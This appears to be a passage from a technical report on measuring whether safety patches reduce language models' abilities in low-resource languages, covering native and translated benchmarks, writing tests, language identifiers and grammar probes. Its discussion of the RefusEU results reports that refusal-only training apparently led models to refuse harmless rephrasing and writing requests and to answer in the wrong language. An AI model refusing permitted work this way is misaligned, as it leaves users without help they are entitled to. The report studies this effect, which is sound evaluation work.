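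*Global PIQA* asked contributors to write items that describe a situation and offer two solutions, one clearly right and one clearly wrong. The solutions should be as similar as possible, the wrong one should not be absurd, and an average native speaker should know the answer. The paper also encouraged contributors to draw on local food, objects, customs and folklore. For Hausa, one native speaker wrote 100 items by hand on themes such as travel, food, school and driving.

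The organisers then removed items that were too easy, such as whether heating water makes it hot or cold. Where more than 100 remained, they dropped items whose two solutions differed greatly in length and favoured culturally specific ones. Most contributors then reviewed their items again and changed 7.3% of them, replacing 22 Malayalam items that made no sense in the language. In an earlier check, the organisers had found two sets whose answer keys often marked the wrong solution as correct. Native speakers had written or checked all of this material, so a single check is not enough.

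Models now do very well in many of these languages. The best scores, in results that include models from 2026, are 98% in Hausa, 99% in Thai, and 90% in both Swahili and Yoruba. The best open model tested, Gemma 4 31B, averaged 84.9% across all the languages. Individual human testers scored between 91% and 100% in the 12 language varieties for which *Global PIQA* reports human results, so some items are probably ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked.

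Gao and colleagues had linguists and subject experts write questions in Lao, drawing on Lao textbooks, laws, encyclopedias and articles on local culture. Each question had one right answer and three plausible wrong ones. Experts then checked for factual errors, unnatural Lao and ambiguous options, and software searched for duplicates. In late 2025, GPT-5 scored 81% to nearly 100% on the school subjects and 67% to 79% on questions about Laos and its society. Human experts scored at least 97% on every subject. The questions about Laos are therefore more promising for testing a strong model, because it can answer many of them correctly but still gets a substantial share wrong.

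### Choosing a test that can reveal a drop

The number of answer options affects how much of a loss the score shows. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly among m options on the rest. Its expected score is

score = k + (1 − k) / m

If a patch makes the model forget 10 answers in every 100, its score on a multiple-choice test with m options falls by 10 × (1 − 1/m) points, because it can still guess some of those answers correctly. The drop is 5 points with two options and 7.5 with four. If the model has to write the answer and can't guess it, the score falls by the full 10 points. A two-option test such as *Global PIQA* therefore shows only about half of the loss.

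A test can also be too hard to show a loss, because a model that starts near the bottom can't get much worse, as with the weak Hausa described earlier. Lin and colleagues measured how much several models' translations between Mandarin and the three Taiwanese languages overlapped in wording with reference translations. Without further training, all the models scored at or very near zero. On the Lao questions, the small open model Ministral-8B scored 22% to 35%, depending on the subject, when guessing would give 25%.

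A very easy test can miss a loss of capability. If a model gets 98% of the Hausa questions right, its score has plenty of room to fall, but the model could forget a lot of harder material and still answer these questions correctly. Its developer needs a harder test, such as professional exams. The same Hausa questions may be about the right difficulty for a smaller model. Developers should therefore check how the unpatched model scores on a test before relying on that test.

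Developers shouldn't keep only the questions that the unpatched model got right, because this can make a retrained model seem to have lost knowledge when it hasn't. For example, a model might know the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guess the other 40, getting 10 right by luck. If the developer keeps only those 70 questions, the model's score on them is 100%. A retrained model that knows the same 60 answers will, on average, guess only 2.5 of the other 10 correctly, so it will score about 89% even though it has forgotten nothing. Choosing questions by how an unrelated model performs on them largely avoids this problem.

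Questions that the model saw in training are also poor evidence. A model that has memorised an answer may still produce it after a patch has damaged its understanding of the language. Exam papers that have been online for years carry this risk. Gao and colleagues keep more than 10,000 Lao questions hidden for this reason, and plan a service that will test models on them and return only overall scores. Those scores won't show which answers changed, so it will be harder to tell a small real drop from chance. Developers can also search the patch's training data for the test questions, which takes little effort because they already have the data.

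Some apparent drops in accuracy are changes in how the model answers. Romanou and colleagues raised GPT-4o's limit from 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer to 512. Its average score rose by 3.1 points, and its Uzbek score by 17.2. In the languages with the largest gains, the model had often explained the context before answering, and the lower limit had cut it off. A safety patch that teaches a model to begin with a warning could lower scores in the same way. Evaluators should allow long answers and count refusals and unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.

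The company hosting a model can affect the score too. Lillepalu and Alumäe noticed that the quality of large open models varied dramatically between hosts, and excluded seven hosts. The patched and unpatched models therefore need the same host as well as the same settings.

The questions should also be in the target language. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) uses English questions about languages such as Swahili, for example how many consonant sounds the letters d and h stand for in the word *fedha*. It uses English so that weak reading comprehension doesn't obscure what a model knows about a language's structure. That suits its purpose, but a patch could make a model much worse at reading and writing Swahili without changing its answers to these questions.

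### Why some questions should require writing

Multiple-choice exams can miss damage to a model's writing. The stripped Llama model, for example, kept its exam scores but answered less often in German and Czech. The Estonian results suggest how much the exams can miss. Lillepalu and Alumäe tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a version of Llama 3.1 8B that the EstLLM project had trained further to improve its Estonian. They also tested two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and found the newer one noticeably worse at Estonian.

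| Model | Exams (%) | Trivia (%) | Declension (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 54.2 | 38.5 | 9.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with Estonian training | 57.5 | 58.6 | 81.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 90.5 | 81.6 | 93.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.6 | 63.8 | 82.2 |

In both pairs of models, exam scores differ by only about 3 points, while declension scores differ by 71 points between the Llama models and 11.5 between the Claude models. An evaluator who ran only the exams would have missed most of the difference. The trivia questions are also multiple-choice, but their scores differ by about 18 to 20 points, so the format alone can't explain the small difference in exam scores. Neither pair isolates a safety patch, so the comparison doesn't show how much a patch would lower declension scores. It is still a good reason to test written Estonian as well as exam knowledge.

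The exam scores also closely matched human preferences. When people compared 12 models' answers to open questions in Estonian, their preferences had a correlation of 0.86 with the exam scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but only 0.48 with scores on a grammar-correction task. However, the 12 models differed greatly in size and ability, and a test can rank such different models well even if its scores barely change when one of the models does.

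Short written answers are the easiest to add, because software can mark them. In the Estonian vocabulary task, models give the word that matches a definition, and synonyms from a dictionary database count as correct. Longer answers, such as those to the 500 open prompts in LaoBench, need a judge. Models rank somewhat differently on these prompts than on the multiple-choice questions.

### Building a small test for an uncovered language

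*Global PIQA*, the widest native test, has no questions in Latvian, Twi or Igala, three languages from the safety studies discussed earlier that developers already try to patch. A developer working on one of them can build a small test, starting with existing material. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, an Icelandic audit from 2026, recommends using school materials, and the Estonian researchers show that exam papers, quiz cards and dictionaries can be turned into questions. State exams would be an obvious source for Latvian. Igala probably has less of this material, so its speakers would have to write more of the questions themselves.

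The team can be small. *KyrgyzLLM-Bench* involved 19 students and four supervisors, all native speakers. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) is a plan for testing translation into two Namibian languages, Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama. It has two reference translators and about 40 volunteers who review text, contribute samples and rate translations. Although it won't test knowledge, it shows that a project can find reviewers even for languages with very few digital resources. *Global PIQA* found contributors through online communities, groups working on low-resource languages and personal contacts.

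A workable plan, based mostly on that project, would run as follows:

1. Ask at least two native speakers to write questions about things that most adult speakers know, such as food, transport, school and local customs. Give them examples of good questions and of questions that are too easy.
2. Include some questions with four options and some that need a written answer of a few words. For the written ones, list every acceptable answer, including spelling variants.
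3. Check the first 10 or 20 questions before the writers continue, so that they don't repeat a mistake a hundred times.
4. Have another speaker answer everything without seeing the key. Wherever the two disagree, correct the question or drop it.
5. Run the unpatched model on the finished test, to check that it scores well above guessing and that the questions are not too easy for it. Fix the test before running the patched model.

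Having a language model draft the questions may not save much work. Two groups that tried this for *Global PIQA* and recorded the results kept only 14.6% and 22% of the drafts. A group working on Tamil called the drafts "consistently inadequate". Drafts are likely to be worst in the languages that most need a new test, since models tend to write poorly in those languages.

*Global PIQA* asked for at least 100 questions per language, which proved small enough a number not to put volunteers off. With 100 questions, each answer moves the score by one percentage point, so only a large drop will stand out from chance. A developer who can pay writers should aim for several hundred. For some languages, the full collection already has more questions than the standard set. It has about 1,400 each in Hindi and Yoruba, though an evaluator should first remove any that were originally written in English.

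Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. Contributors to *Global PIQA* had almost three months between the announcement and the deadline, and one group spent a month adapting sentences that family and friends had said. The contributors were volunteers who were offered co-authorship, so the project can't be used to estimate what paid writers would cost. Running the full test on Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost only $61, or less than 50 cents per language variety. Running GPT-4o on all 197,243 questions in INCLUDE cost more than $1,000, but average scores on INCLUDE's smallest subset, with 10,770 questions, were within about one point of those on the larger public subset.

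A developer who expects to patch the model again should publish a few sample questions and keep the rest offline. Otherwise the test may end up in the next model's training data.

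## What English scores and translated tests miss

Writing a good test in the target language can take months, so many developers use a substitute. Some only check that the patched model's English scores haven't dropped. Others run an English exam that people or software have translated into the target language. English scores are weak evidence because a patch can damage a model's Latvian without affecting its English. A translated exam at least requires the model to read Latvian, but a model can keep its score on one and still do much worse work in the language.

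### An exam that barely moved

Krasnodębska and colleagues ran a translated exam and a writing test on the same patched models and got conflicting results. Their dataset, RefusEU, contains harmful requests in 12 European languages, each paired with a preferred refusal and a rejected harmful answer. They used it for DPO on stripped copies of two Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Their "balanced" version of the patch used 2,889 examples in each language. The other versions used only English, only the six high-resource languages, or every language except English.

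The test was Global MMLU, which covers nine of the 12 languages. Nearly every drop in score was smaller than about 0.6 points, and the largest was 0.74, for the big model in Lithuanian. From this, the researchers conclude that multilingual training can make a model safer "without degrading general performance".

For the writing test, they prepared 50 prompts per language that asked for a rephrased text, an opinion or a polite request. gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, graded the answers from 1 to 5 for fluency and for "correctness". Its instructions put grammar and spelling under fluency and define correctness as doing what the prompt asked with the right meaning, so the table below calls correctness "task fulfilment". The table shows the large model before and after the balanced patch, where "before" means the stripped copy, not the model Meta released.

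| Language | Exam score (%) | Fluency (1–5) | Task fulfilment (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80.9 → 80.9 | 4.90 → 4.83 | 4.88 → 4.56 |
| German | 73.9 → 73.7 | 4.07 → 4.87 | 4.34 → 4.52 |
| Polish | 71.8 → 71.7 | 4.30 → 4.90 | 4.38 → 4.08 |
| Czech | 72.5 → 72.3 | 4.30 → 4.80 | 4.48 → 4.00 |
| Lithuanian | 61.3 → 60.6 | 3.80 → 4.16 | 4.04 → 2.76 |
| Slovak | no questions | 4.10 → 2.46 | 4.24 → 3.78 |
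| Slovenian | no questions | 3.87 → 4.33 | 3.74 → 2.68 |
| Latvian | no questions | 3.70 → 4.03 | 4.04 → 2.58 |

In Lithuanian, the exam score fell by less than one point, while task fulfilment fell by 1.28 on a 1-to-5 scale. Latvian and Slovenian, which Global MMLU does not cover, also lost more than a point on task fulfilment. A developer who ran only the exam would have missed these losses.

Fluency rose in most of the same languages. Over-refusal could explain both changes, because the patch trained the model only to refuse, and a polite refusal to rephrase a paragraph is fluent but doesn't do the task. Counting refusals among the answers would test this guess.

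Chance probably doesn't explain drops this large. If grades typically differ from their average by about one point, chance would typically change the difference between two averages of 50 grades by about 0.2. The use of a single judge is a bigger worry, since there are no native speakers' grades to check it against. The fluency scores may also be based on fewer than 50 answers, because 50 whole-number grades can't produce an average such as 4.87.

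The tables for the small model are less trustworthy. In the six low-resource languages, the stripped copy has identical grades for fluency and task fulfilment, probably because of a copying error, and every drop in those languages is measured from these grades. At face value, average task fulfilment fell from 2.05 to 1.71 after the balanced patch and to 1.14, close to the lowest possible grade, after the English-only patch. Average fluency rose after three of the four patches, although the paper's text describes a drop.

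The choice of starting model also matters. In the low-resource languages, the released small model scored 2.67 for task fulfilment. The balanced patch left the model 0.34 below the stripped copy and 0.96 below the released model. On the exam in Korean, a language outside the training data, the same patch left the model 0.7 points below the stripped copy and 2.9 below the released model. Most of the loss relative to the released model came from the stripping, which a developer who patches an ordinary model would avoid.

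Language consistency fell furthest in the small model. After the English-only patch, the share of answers in the right language dropped from 88% to 45% in German and from 74% to 23% in Slovak. The drop of nearly 40% cited earlier for German and Czech comes from the paper's text, but its table shows drops of 41 to 50 percentage points in the worst-hit languages. Training in the target language did not always prevent this. The balanced patch included as many French refusals as English ones, but the share of answers in the right language still fell from 98% to 22% in French. The large model stayed close to 100% in nearly every case.

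These shares seem to come from the answers to harmful requests, so they mostly show which language the model refuses in. A German speaker who gets a refusal in English is worse off, but the figures don't show that the model would also answer a harmless German question in English.

Krasnodębska and colleagues also had another model translate the writing prompts into English and the answers back. In the low-resource languages, the small models got better grades this way than when they answered directly. They could evidently do more in English than they could express in Latvian or Slovak.

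### Broken questions shrink a drop

Poor translation makes a small capability loss harder to see. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* examined 12 tests used for Icelandic. Three of its authors, all trained in Icelandic linguistics and language technology, rated about a tenth of each test, up to 250 items. They rated each item as valid, flawed or severely flawed, with the last category covering wrong answers and clearly bad machine translation.

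Two versions of ARC, a set of American school science questions, differed widely in quality even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, translated both. In the version that the European leaderboard EuroEval uses, only 20% of the sampled items were valid and 37% were severely flawed. In the version from the Icelandic company Miðeind, 55% were valid and 7% were severely flawed. HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, had the worst result, with no valid items among the 250 machine-translated ones sampled. By contrast, the raters found no severely flawed items in a reasoning test that people had translated and localized.

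Some translation errors make a question meaningless. One item in EuroEval's ARC consists of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times. Miðeind's version changed Louis Pasteur to "Louis Guðmundsson" in a question about his method for treating milk, which removes the clue. Tests labeled as human-translated can also contain errors. In the reading test Belebele, which supposedly involved no machine translation, the correct answer to one question was the country Turkey, but the Icelandic version uses the word for the bird.

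The ratings are rough. The raters knew which tests were machine-translated, which may have made them harsher. Their agreement was only 0.39 out of a perfect 1 on EuroEval's ARC and even lower on HellaSwag, though on HellaSwag they disagreed only about how bad the items were.

A simple calculation shows how broken items affect a before-and-after comparison. Suppose a share f of the items can't register a change in the model, because it gets them right or wrong for reasons unrelated to its Icelandic. Then

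measured drop = (1 − f) × true drop

If f is 37%, a patch that would lower scores by 5 points on a clean test appears to lower them by 0.63 × 5, or about 3.2 points. If the items with lesser flaws were also useless, only the valid 20% would count and the drop would appear as 1 point.

A smaller drop is also harder to distinguish from chance. With 37% of the items broken, the evaluator needs about 1.6 times as many items to detect the drop with the same confidence if the model's answers to the broken items never change, and about 2.5 times as many if those answers change at random as often as the others do.

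The audit didn't measure the effect on any model's score, and it notes that a model may understand a badly translated question and answer it correctly, so the true f could be well below 37%. But a model that guesses the English question behind the bad Icelandic is partly relying on its English, so a patch that harmed only its Icelandic might not change its answer.

Broken items also distort comparisons between languages. If a patch lowers true accuracy by 5 points in both German and Icelandic, but only the Icelandic test is full of errors, the measured loss will be smaller in Icelandic. Machine translation tends to be worst in languages with little text, so translated tests will usually understate losses in the languages where developers have most reason to expect them.

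### Whether translated scores track what users value

Translated tests might still be useful if models that score well on them also give answers that users like. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, checked this for 30 models. They ranked them by test score and again by votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Then they calculated how well the two rankings agreed in each language, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

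In Chinese, scores on a test made from Chinese exams had a correlation of 0.682 with users' votes. For MMLU translated into Chinese, the correlation was 0.473 with machine translation and 0.487 with human translation. Human translation brought similarly small improvements in the other four languages.

Whether the questions are native or translated can't be the whole explanation, though. The machine-translated version of ARC reached 0.818 in Chinese, and a translated set of school maths problems reached 0.855, both higher than the native exams. Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning depends less on the language and suffers less from translation errors. They compared native and translated versions of a similar exam in Chinese only, so the evidence for the native test's advantage comes from one language.

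They also examined samples of 10,000 user requests to models in each of six languages, and writing tasks made up 30% to 45%. But of the roughly 2,000 papers on multilingual tests that they reviewed, two thirds dealt only with tasks such as classification or choosing an answer, and fewer than a quarter dealt only with generating text.

Thellmann and colleagues object that comparisons like this one don't control for a model's general strength. A strong model does well on almost any test and also pleases users, so test scores can correlate with users' votes even if the test measures nothing specific to Chinese. This is a good reason to distrust the high correlations for science and maths. It is a weaker objection to the gap between native and translated exams, because both were run on the same models, but the gap could still arise if general strength affects scores more on one exam than on the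 other.

Their own study asks whether a translated test can stand in for a native one once general strength is taken out. They gave 29 models seven native question sets in five Nordic and Baltic languages, along with MMLU in the same languages. For each set they first predicted a model's native score from its size and its score on Belebele in that language. Then they added the MMLU score and checked whether the prediction improved:

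native score = a + b × log(size) + c × reading score + d × translated MMLU score

MMLU helped most with the Swedish entrance and licensing exams, where it explained a further 12.8% of the variation between models. The improvement was clear for four of the seven sets, uncertain for the Danish citizenship exams and a small Estonian set, and no larger than chance could produce for the questions about Swedish people and events. These last questions were also the only ones that the models had to answer in their own words, so either the local content or the format could be responsible.

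Translated MMLU ranked about 95% of model pairs in the same order as the Swedish exams did, but only about 75% in the same order as the questions about Sweden. A translated exam is therefore a reasonable substitute for a native test of similar school subjects, but a poor one for a test of local knowledge.

Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, limited the role of general strength differently, by comparing only models of a similar standard. They tested three large open models, each with and without an extended reasoning mode. The correlation with users' votes was −0.09 for scores on a translated maths competition and −0.26 for scores on INCLUDE, the collection of local exams described earlier. With only six model versions, neither figure can be distinguished from zero, so they don't show that higher scores go with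 worse answers.

Skorobogat and colleagues sorted one model's mistakes by hand in 11 languages and found that in most INCLUDE errors, the model understood the question but didn't know the answer. These knowledge gaps accounted for over 96% of INCLUDE errors in Bengali and Chinese. INCLUDE scores also had a correlation of 0.83 with scores on a hard English knowledge test. Native exams, like translated ones, may therefore mostly measure knowledge.

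### Round trips as a substitute

Skorobogat and colleagues propose a different proxy. The model translates an English text into another language and back, and a judge compares the two English texts. The judge, Grok 4.1 Fast, subtracts 1 point for a small error, 5 for a serious one and 25 for a complete loss of meaning. A translation passes if it keeps at least 80 of 100 points. For the same six model versions, the pass rate correlated with users' votes at 0.94. This correlation is probably not due to chance, but it comes from seven widely spoken languages, such as French and Korean.

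Round-trip translation is appealing for low-resource languages because nobody has to read Hausa, for example, to run the test. The main benchmark includes a chain from English through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic and back to English. Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, succeeded on 78.5% of the texts, while many of the other models succeeded on fewer than 5%. A failure in this chain doesn't show which of the four languages caused it, so someone evaluating a Hausa patch should translate only into Hausa and back.

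Clumsy phrasing or the wrong level of politeness in the Hausa may disappear when the text is translated back into English. Skorobogat and colleagues acknowledged this problem and tested for it with 480 difficult items, such as idioms and ambiguous words. The models ranked much as they did on the main benchmark. That is reassuring for choosing between models, but it doesn't show that a round trip would detect the change if a patch made one model's Hausa slightly stiffer.

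An evaluator can at least separate reading from writing by having the unpatched model do the return translation for both versions. Any difference must then come from the Hausa each version wrote. This would reveal lost or altered meaning, and native speakers could then concentrate on style.

Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation*, argue more broadly for translation as a first check. They tested 14 models on nine multilingual tests and automatically scored the models' translations from English. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model and their main example, the three best measures of translation quality had median correlations of 0.87 to 0.91 with the test scores. Checking a model's translations would then be an easy way to find the languages where it is weak, including languages that have no other test.

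Some of these correlations are probably too high. A few are based on as few as three languages. The Belebele reading test also takes its passages from FLORES-200, one of the three collections that the models had to translate, although the correlation stayed high with another collection. The correlation was weakest for INCLUDE, at 0.62, which suggests that translation quality predicts scores on translated tests better than scores on local exams. Issaka and colleagues recommend using translation quality only for screening, followed by tests of the specific task.

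### Ranking models and detecting a change

*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) offers the best defence of translated tests. Native speakers wrote 500 questions for each of 31 languages about topics well known locally, and people translated the English questions into the other 30 languages. A model's scores on the local and translated questions could differ by up to 22 points, but the 11 models ranked in the same order on average with either set. Replacing human translation with machine translation lowered every model's average score but hardly changed the order.

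This evidence supports using translated tests to choose between models. Hupkes and Bogoychev are more doubtful about using them to develop a model or to decide which language needs work. Assessing a patch is closer to those uses, because the evaluator already has the model and wants to know whether the patch made it slightly worse in one language.

A test can rank models perfectly and still be almost blind to such a change. Suppose an exam score depends 90% on general knowledge, K, and 10% on command of the language, L:

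score = 0.9 × K + 0.1 × L

In an invented example, K and L are equal in each of three models, at 40, 60 and 80, so the models' exam scores are also 40, 60 and 80. The exam ranks their command of the language correctly, because the models that know more also write better. A patch then lowers the best model's L from 80 to 60 without changing its knowledge. Its score falls by 2 points, to 78, and it still comes first. The small Llama model behaved much like this when its exam scores held steady and its task fulfilment in low-resource languages collapsed.

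The high correlations in this literature therefore can't be assumed to hold for patches. Most come from comparing different models, which vary widely in general ability. Issaka and colleagues compare languages within one model and show that when a model translates badly into a language, it usually does badly on other tests in that language. Neither comparison shows whether a patched model will translate worse in proportion to the capability it has lost.

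If the gap of up to 22 points exists only because the translated questions are easier than the local ones, it largely cancels out when an evaluator compares scores before and after a patch, since the translated questions are easier both times. It doesn't cancel out when the evaluator compares losses between languages, because a score near the bottom has less room to fall.

Broken items, however, hide part of a loss even if they don't affect rankings. The Swedish results also partly apply to measuring such a loss. If translated MMLU reveals little about which models are good at answering questions about Sweden, it probably won't reveal that a patch has made one model worse at answering questions about Swedish politicians.

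Evaluators should therefore investigate a clear drop on a translated exam once they have ruled out refusals and answers in the wrong format, because something in how the model handles the language has probably changed. A steady score rules out a large loss of exam knowledge, but it doesn't rule out much else.

### How patches come to look free

Claims that a safety patch does not reduce a model's capability often rest on tests like these. The study of steering in four Nigerian languages, described earlier, relied on an exam in English. *CONGRAD* used Global MMLU, which is better evidence because the model had to read each language. However, the questions were translated, and the model never had to write an answer. Krasnodębska and colleagues based their conclusion about general performance on the same exam, despite the results of their own writing test.

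Reports on leading models use similar tests. According to Skorobogat and colleagues, developers mostly report multilingual ability through translated maths problems and multiple-choice knowledge tests. OpenAI's translated version of MMLU is a common choice. These scores help buyers compare finished models, but they can't show how much safety training reduced a model's capabilities, because that also requires a score from before the training.

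Averaging over many languages makes a loss even harder to find. If a patch lowers scores by 9 points in one language and leaves 14 others unchanged, the average falls by only 0.6 points. If 37% of the test items in the affected language are broken, the measured loss there shrinks to 5.7 points and the average falls by less than 0.4. A developer could report that average truthfully and conclude that the patch had not reduced capability.

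A developer who wants to support such a claim should publish the scores for each target language before and after the patch, and say who wrote or translated the questions. At least one test should require the model to write in the target language. If only English scores are available, the developer can accurately claim only that the patch did not measurably harm the model's English.

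## Measuring fluency and grammar automatically

A patched model can keep its exam scores while its writing gets worse, so evaluators also have to test the writing itself. Native speakers do this best, but they are slow and expensive. Software can find many of the faults first. The simplest checks take minutes and catch gross failures, such as answers in the wrong language. More complex checks use the model's internal probabilities or a specially trained scorer to find bad grammar and prose that sounds translated.

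### Answers in the wrong language

Language consistency fell sharply in some of the patched Llama models described earlier. To measure it, evaluators run each answer through a language identifier, a small program that guesses which language a text is in. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark for this in 15 languages. Its main measure is the line-level pass rate, the share of answers in which every line is in the right language.

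Post-training alone can make a model answer in the wrong language. In six languages, including Arabic and Korean, the base version of Llama 3 70B passed the language check 94.7% of the time, while the instruction-tuned version passed only 12.1% of the time, mostly because it answered in English. In the same study, a Cohere base model's pass rate fell from 86% to 78% after SFT in English, and to 74% after further preference training in English. When 10% of the SFT data was in other languages, the pass rate rose to 98%. A safety patch trained only on English refusals carries the same risk.

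Single foreign words are harder to find because language identifiers need several words. For languages such as Arabic and Korean, Marchisio and colleagues search the answer for common English words. For languages in the Latin alphabet, they look only for characters from other scripts, so they miss an English word in a Hausa or Latvian sentence.

The names of these measures can also mislead, because similar names can refer to different calculations. Marchisio and colleagues' "word-level pass rate" is the share of answers that contain no stray words from another language. *TLPO* (2026) uses "word pass rate" for the share of words written entirely in the target language's characters. A model that puts one English word into every 100-word Arabic answer would score 0% on the first measure and 99% on the second.

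The benchmark has some blind spots that matter especially for safety patches. It doesn't run the identifier on lines of four words or fewer, so a patched model that replies "I can't help" to a Korean question could pass. Shorter answers also have fewer places to switch language, so a patch that shortens answers can appear to improve consistency. Sampling settings also affect the results. When the researchers raised the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0, which makes word choices more random, the share of answers without stray words fell from 96% to 87%.

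### Identifiers and closely related languages

A model may also answer in a neighbouring language. In *Left Behind*, Beibitkhan (2026) found that Aya Expanse, a multilingual model from Cohere, often answered Kazakh questions in Kyrgyz. Both languages use the Cyrillic alphabet, so a check for foreign scripts would miss this. The answers could be identified as Kyrgyz because they lacked the letters that Kazakh has and Kyrgyz does not.

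Language identifiers also confuse closely related languages. Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenLID-v3* that an earlier version of their identifier had no label for Serbian in the Latin alphabet and labelled it Bosnian or Croatian. About half of the text labelled Bosnian in one large web collection was Serbian. The new version has the missing label but still recognised only 48% of the Bosnian sentences in a set of parliamentary speeches. Some of those sentences would be equally correct in Croatian or Serbian, so no identifier could label them all correctly.

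Identifiers can also have a "trash bin", a language label they give to computer code, broken text and languages they don't know. In the same web collection, that label was Ligurian, a language of northern Italy. If a patch made a model's Ligurian incoherent, such an identifier might still count the answers as Ligurian. OpenLID-v3 reduces this risk with a separate label for text that isn't in any language.

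Fedorova and colleagues cite a language identifier that scored 98% on a benchmark, but typically only 5% of the web text it collected was in the intended language. *What Language is This?* (2026) explains that the web contains so much text in common languages that even a tiny mislabelled share can exceed everything written in a rare one. Patch evaluations mostly avoid this problem because the prompts, and usually the answers, are in the target language.

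Ordinary identifier errors still shrink a measured loss. Suppose an identifier accepts a share h of the answers that really are in Hausa and wrongly accepts a share w of the others. Then

measured drop = (h − w) × true drop

If h is 90% and w is 10%, a true fall of 20 points in language consistency appears as a fall of 16. The formula assumes that the patch doesn't change h. If the patched model's Hausa becomes clumsier, the identifier may reject more of it, making bad Hausa look like a switch to another language. Evaluators should therefore read a sample of the rejected answers or have a Hausa speaker do so. They can also measure h beforehand by running the identifier on text by native writers.

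Requiring two language identifiers to agree makes wrong acceptances less common, but it can also reject almost all of the text. Fedorova and colleagues' identifier and another one never agreed on a correct label for posts by Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian Twitter users.

### Loops and unfinished answers

A damaged model sometimes repeats a phrase until it reaches its length limit. To detect this, software can count how many four-word sequences in an answer appeared earlier in it. Some repetition is normal, especially in lists, so the useful figure is the change from the unpatched model. Counting repeats across answers also finds stock refusals, which look normal individually.

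Evaluators should also count the answers that stop because they reached the length limit. Models usually split text in low-resource languages into more tokens, so the same limit allows a shorter answer in Hausa than in English. The writing itself may be fine, so evaluators should raise the limit, as with the exam answers described earlier.

Neither check can distinguish good prose from bad. A short, complete answer full of wrong case endings passes both.

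### The probability of native text

A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, given the tokens before it. Perplexity summarises these probabilities over a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token given the preceding text) )

A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. To test a patch, evaluators compute the model's perplexity on passages by native writers before and after applying it. A clear rise means the model has become worse at predicting the language. Hawkins and colleagues used this test in the study of harmless training described earlier, where training in Irish helped some models and harmed others.

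A model normally splits text into the same tokens before and after a safety intervention, so its two perplexities are directly comparable. Perplexities in Hausa and English can't be compared this way, because the same content takes a different number of tokens in each language. Perplexity is also weak evidence of what the model writes when someone asks it a question. A model trained on thousands of refusals might predict newspaper text a little worse just because it now expects a different kind of text.

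Some researchers instead use a second model to compute the perplexity of the first model's answers. *Lost in Literalism* (2025) treats low perplexity as a sign of natural translation. But repetitive text also has low perplexity because it is easy to predict, so evaluators should remove loops first. The second model must also know the language well, so the method doesn't work for languages that no model writes well.

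### How minimal pairs test grammar

A minimal pair consists of two sentences that differ in one detail, with only one of them grammatical:

- Many details remain to be worked out.
- Many details remains to be worked out.

The evaluator computes the probability the model gives each sentence in a pair and counts the pair as correct if the grammatical sentence is more probable. Random guessing would score 50%. The model doesn't have to follow an instruction or write anything, so refusals and formatting errors can't affect the score.

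MultiBLiMP, the largest collection, has more than 120,000 such pairs in 101 languages. Software made the wrong sentence in each pair by changing one word form in a sentence from an annotated text collection. In *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), which introduced the test, small models, each trained on a single language, scored highest in several smaller languages, including Welsh (99.4%) and Wolof (97%). A high score therefore shows that a model has learned these grammatical rules, but not that it would be a useful assistant.

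### What post-training does to grammar

Chen and Jumelet used MultiBLiMP to compare base models with their fully post-trained versions. The difference in accuracy is their "linguistic alignment tax", introduced earlier. They tested six families of open models: Gemma 3 and 4, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and 3.5, and TinyAya, a small multilingual model from Cohere.

As in the earlier Hausa example, a lost point means more where the model was closer to guessing, so Chen and Jumelet divide the loss by the base model's margin over 50%:

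normalized tax = (base accuracy − post-trained accuracy) / (base accuracy − 0.5)

In Hebrew, the largest Gemma 3 model started at 92.2% and lost 7.9 points, so its normalized tax is 7.9 / 42.2, or about 19%. In English it started at 99.2% and lost 3.0 points, which gives 3.0 / 49.2, or about 6%. The raw loss in Hebrew is 2.6 times the loss in English, and the normalized tax is about three times the English one.

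Chen and Jumelet conclude that low-resource languages lose the most, but this conclusion depends on the normalization. The table groups languages into tiers by how much web text each has, and averages the results of the largest model in each family over each tier. The last column applies the formula to these averages.

| Amount of web text | Base accuracy (%) | After post-training (%) | Points lost | Normalized tax |
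|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (7 languages) | 97.9 | 94.5 | 3.3 | 7% |
| High (38) | 93.9 | 89.9 | 3.9 | 9% |
| Medium (20) | 83.2 | 79.0 | 4.2 | 13% |
| Low or none (36) | 65.3 | 62.5 | 2.8 | 18% |

The lowest tier lost the fewest points but the largest share of its margin above chance. The second result is less reliable. Suppose a model only guesses in some language and gets 55% by luck. If it scores 50% after post-training, its normalized tax is 100%, although it had no knowledge to lose. If it had scored 45% at first, Chen and Jumelet would have excluded the language, because the formula doesn't work below 50%. Keeping only the lucky cases inflates the tax in the lowest tier.

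In the largest Gemma 3 model, the tax is about 7% in the highest resource tier and 21% in the lowest. The lowest tier's tax is still at least 17% after dropping the languages with the fewest pairs, so tiny tests alone don't explain the gap. But in the next smaller Gemma 3 model, the lowest tier's tax is only 12%. The lowest tier includes Gothic, Hittite and other dead languages, and Latvian counts as high-resource, so the tiers are a poor guide to what would happen in Hausa.

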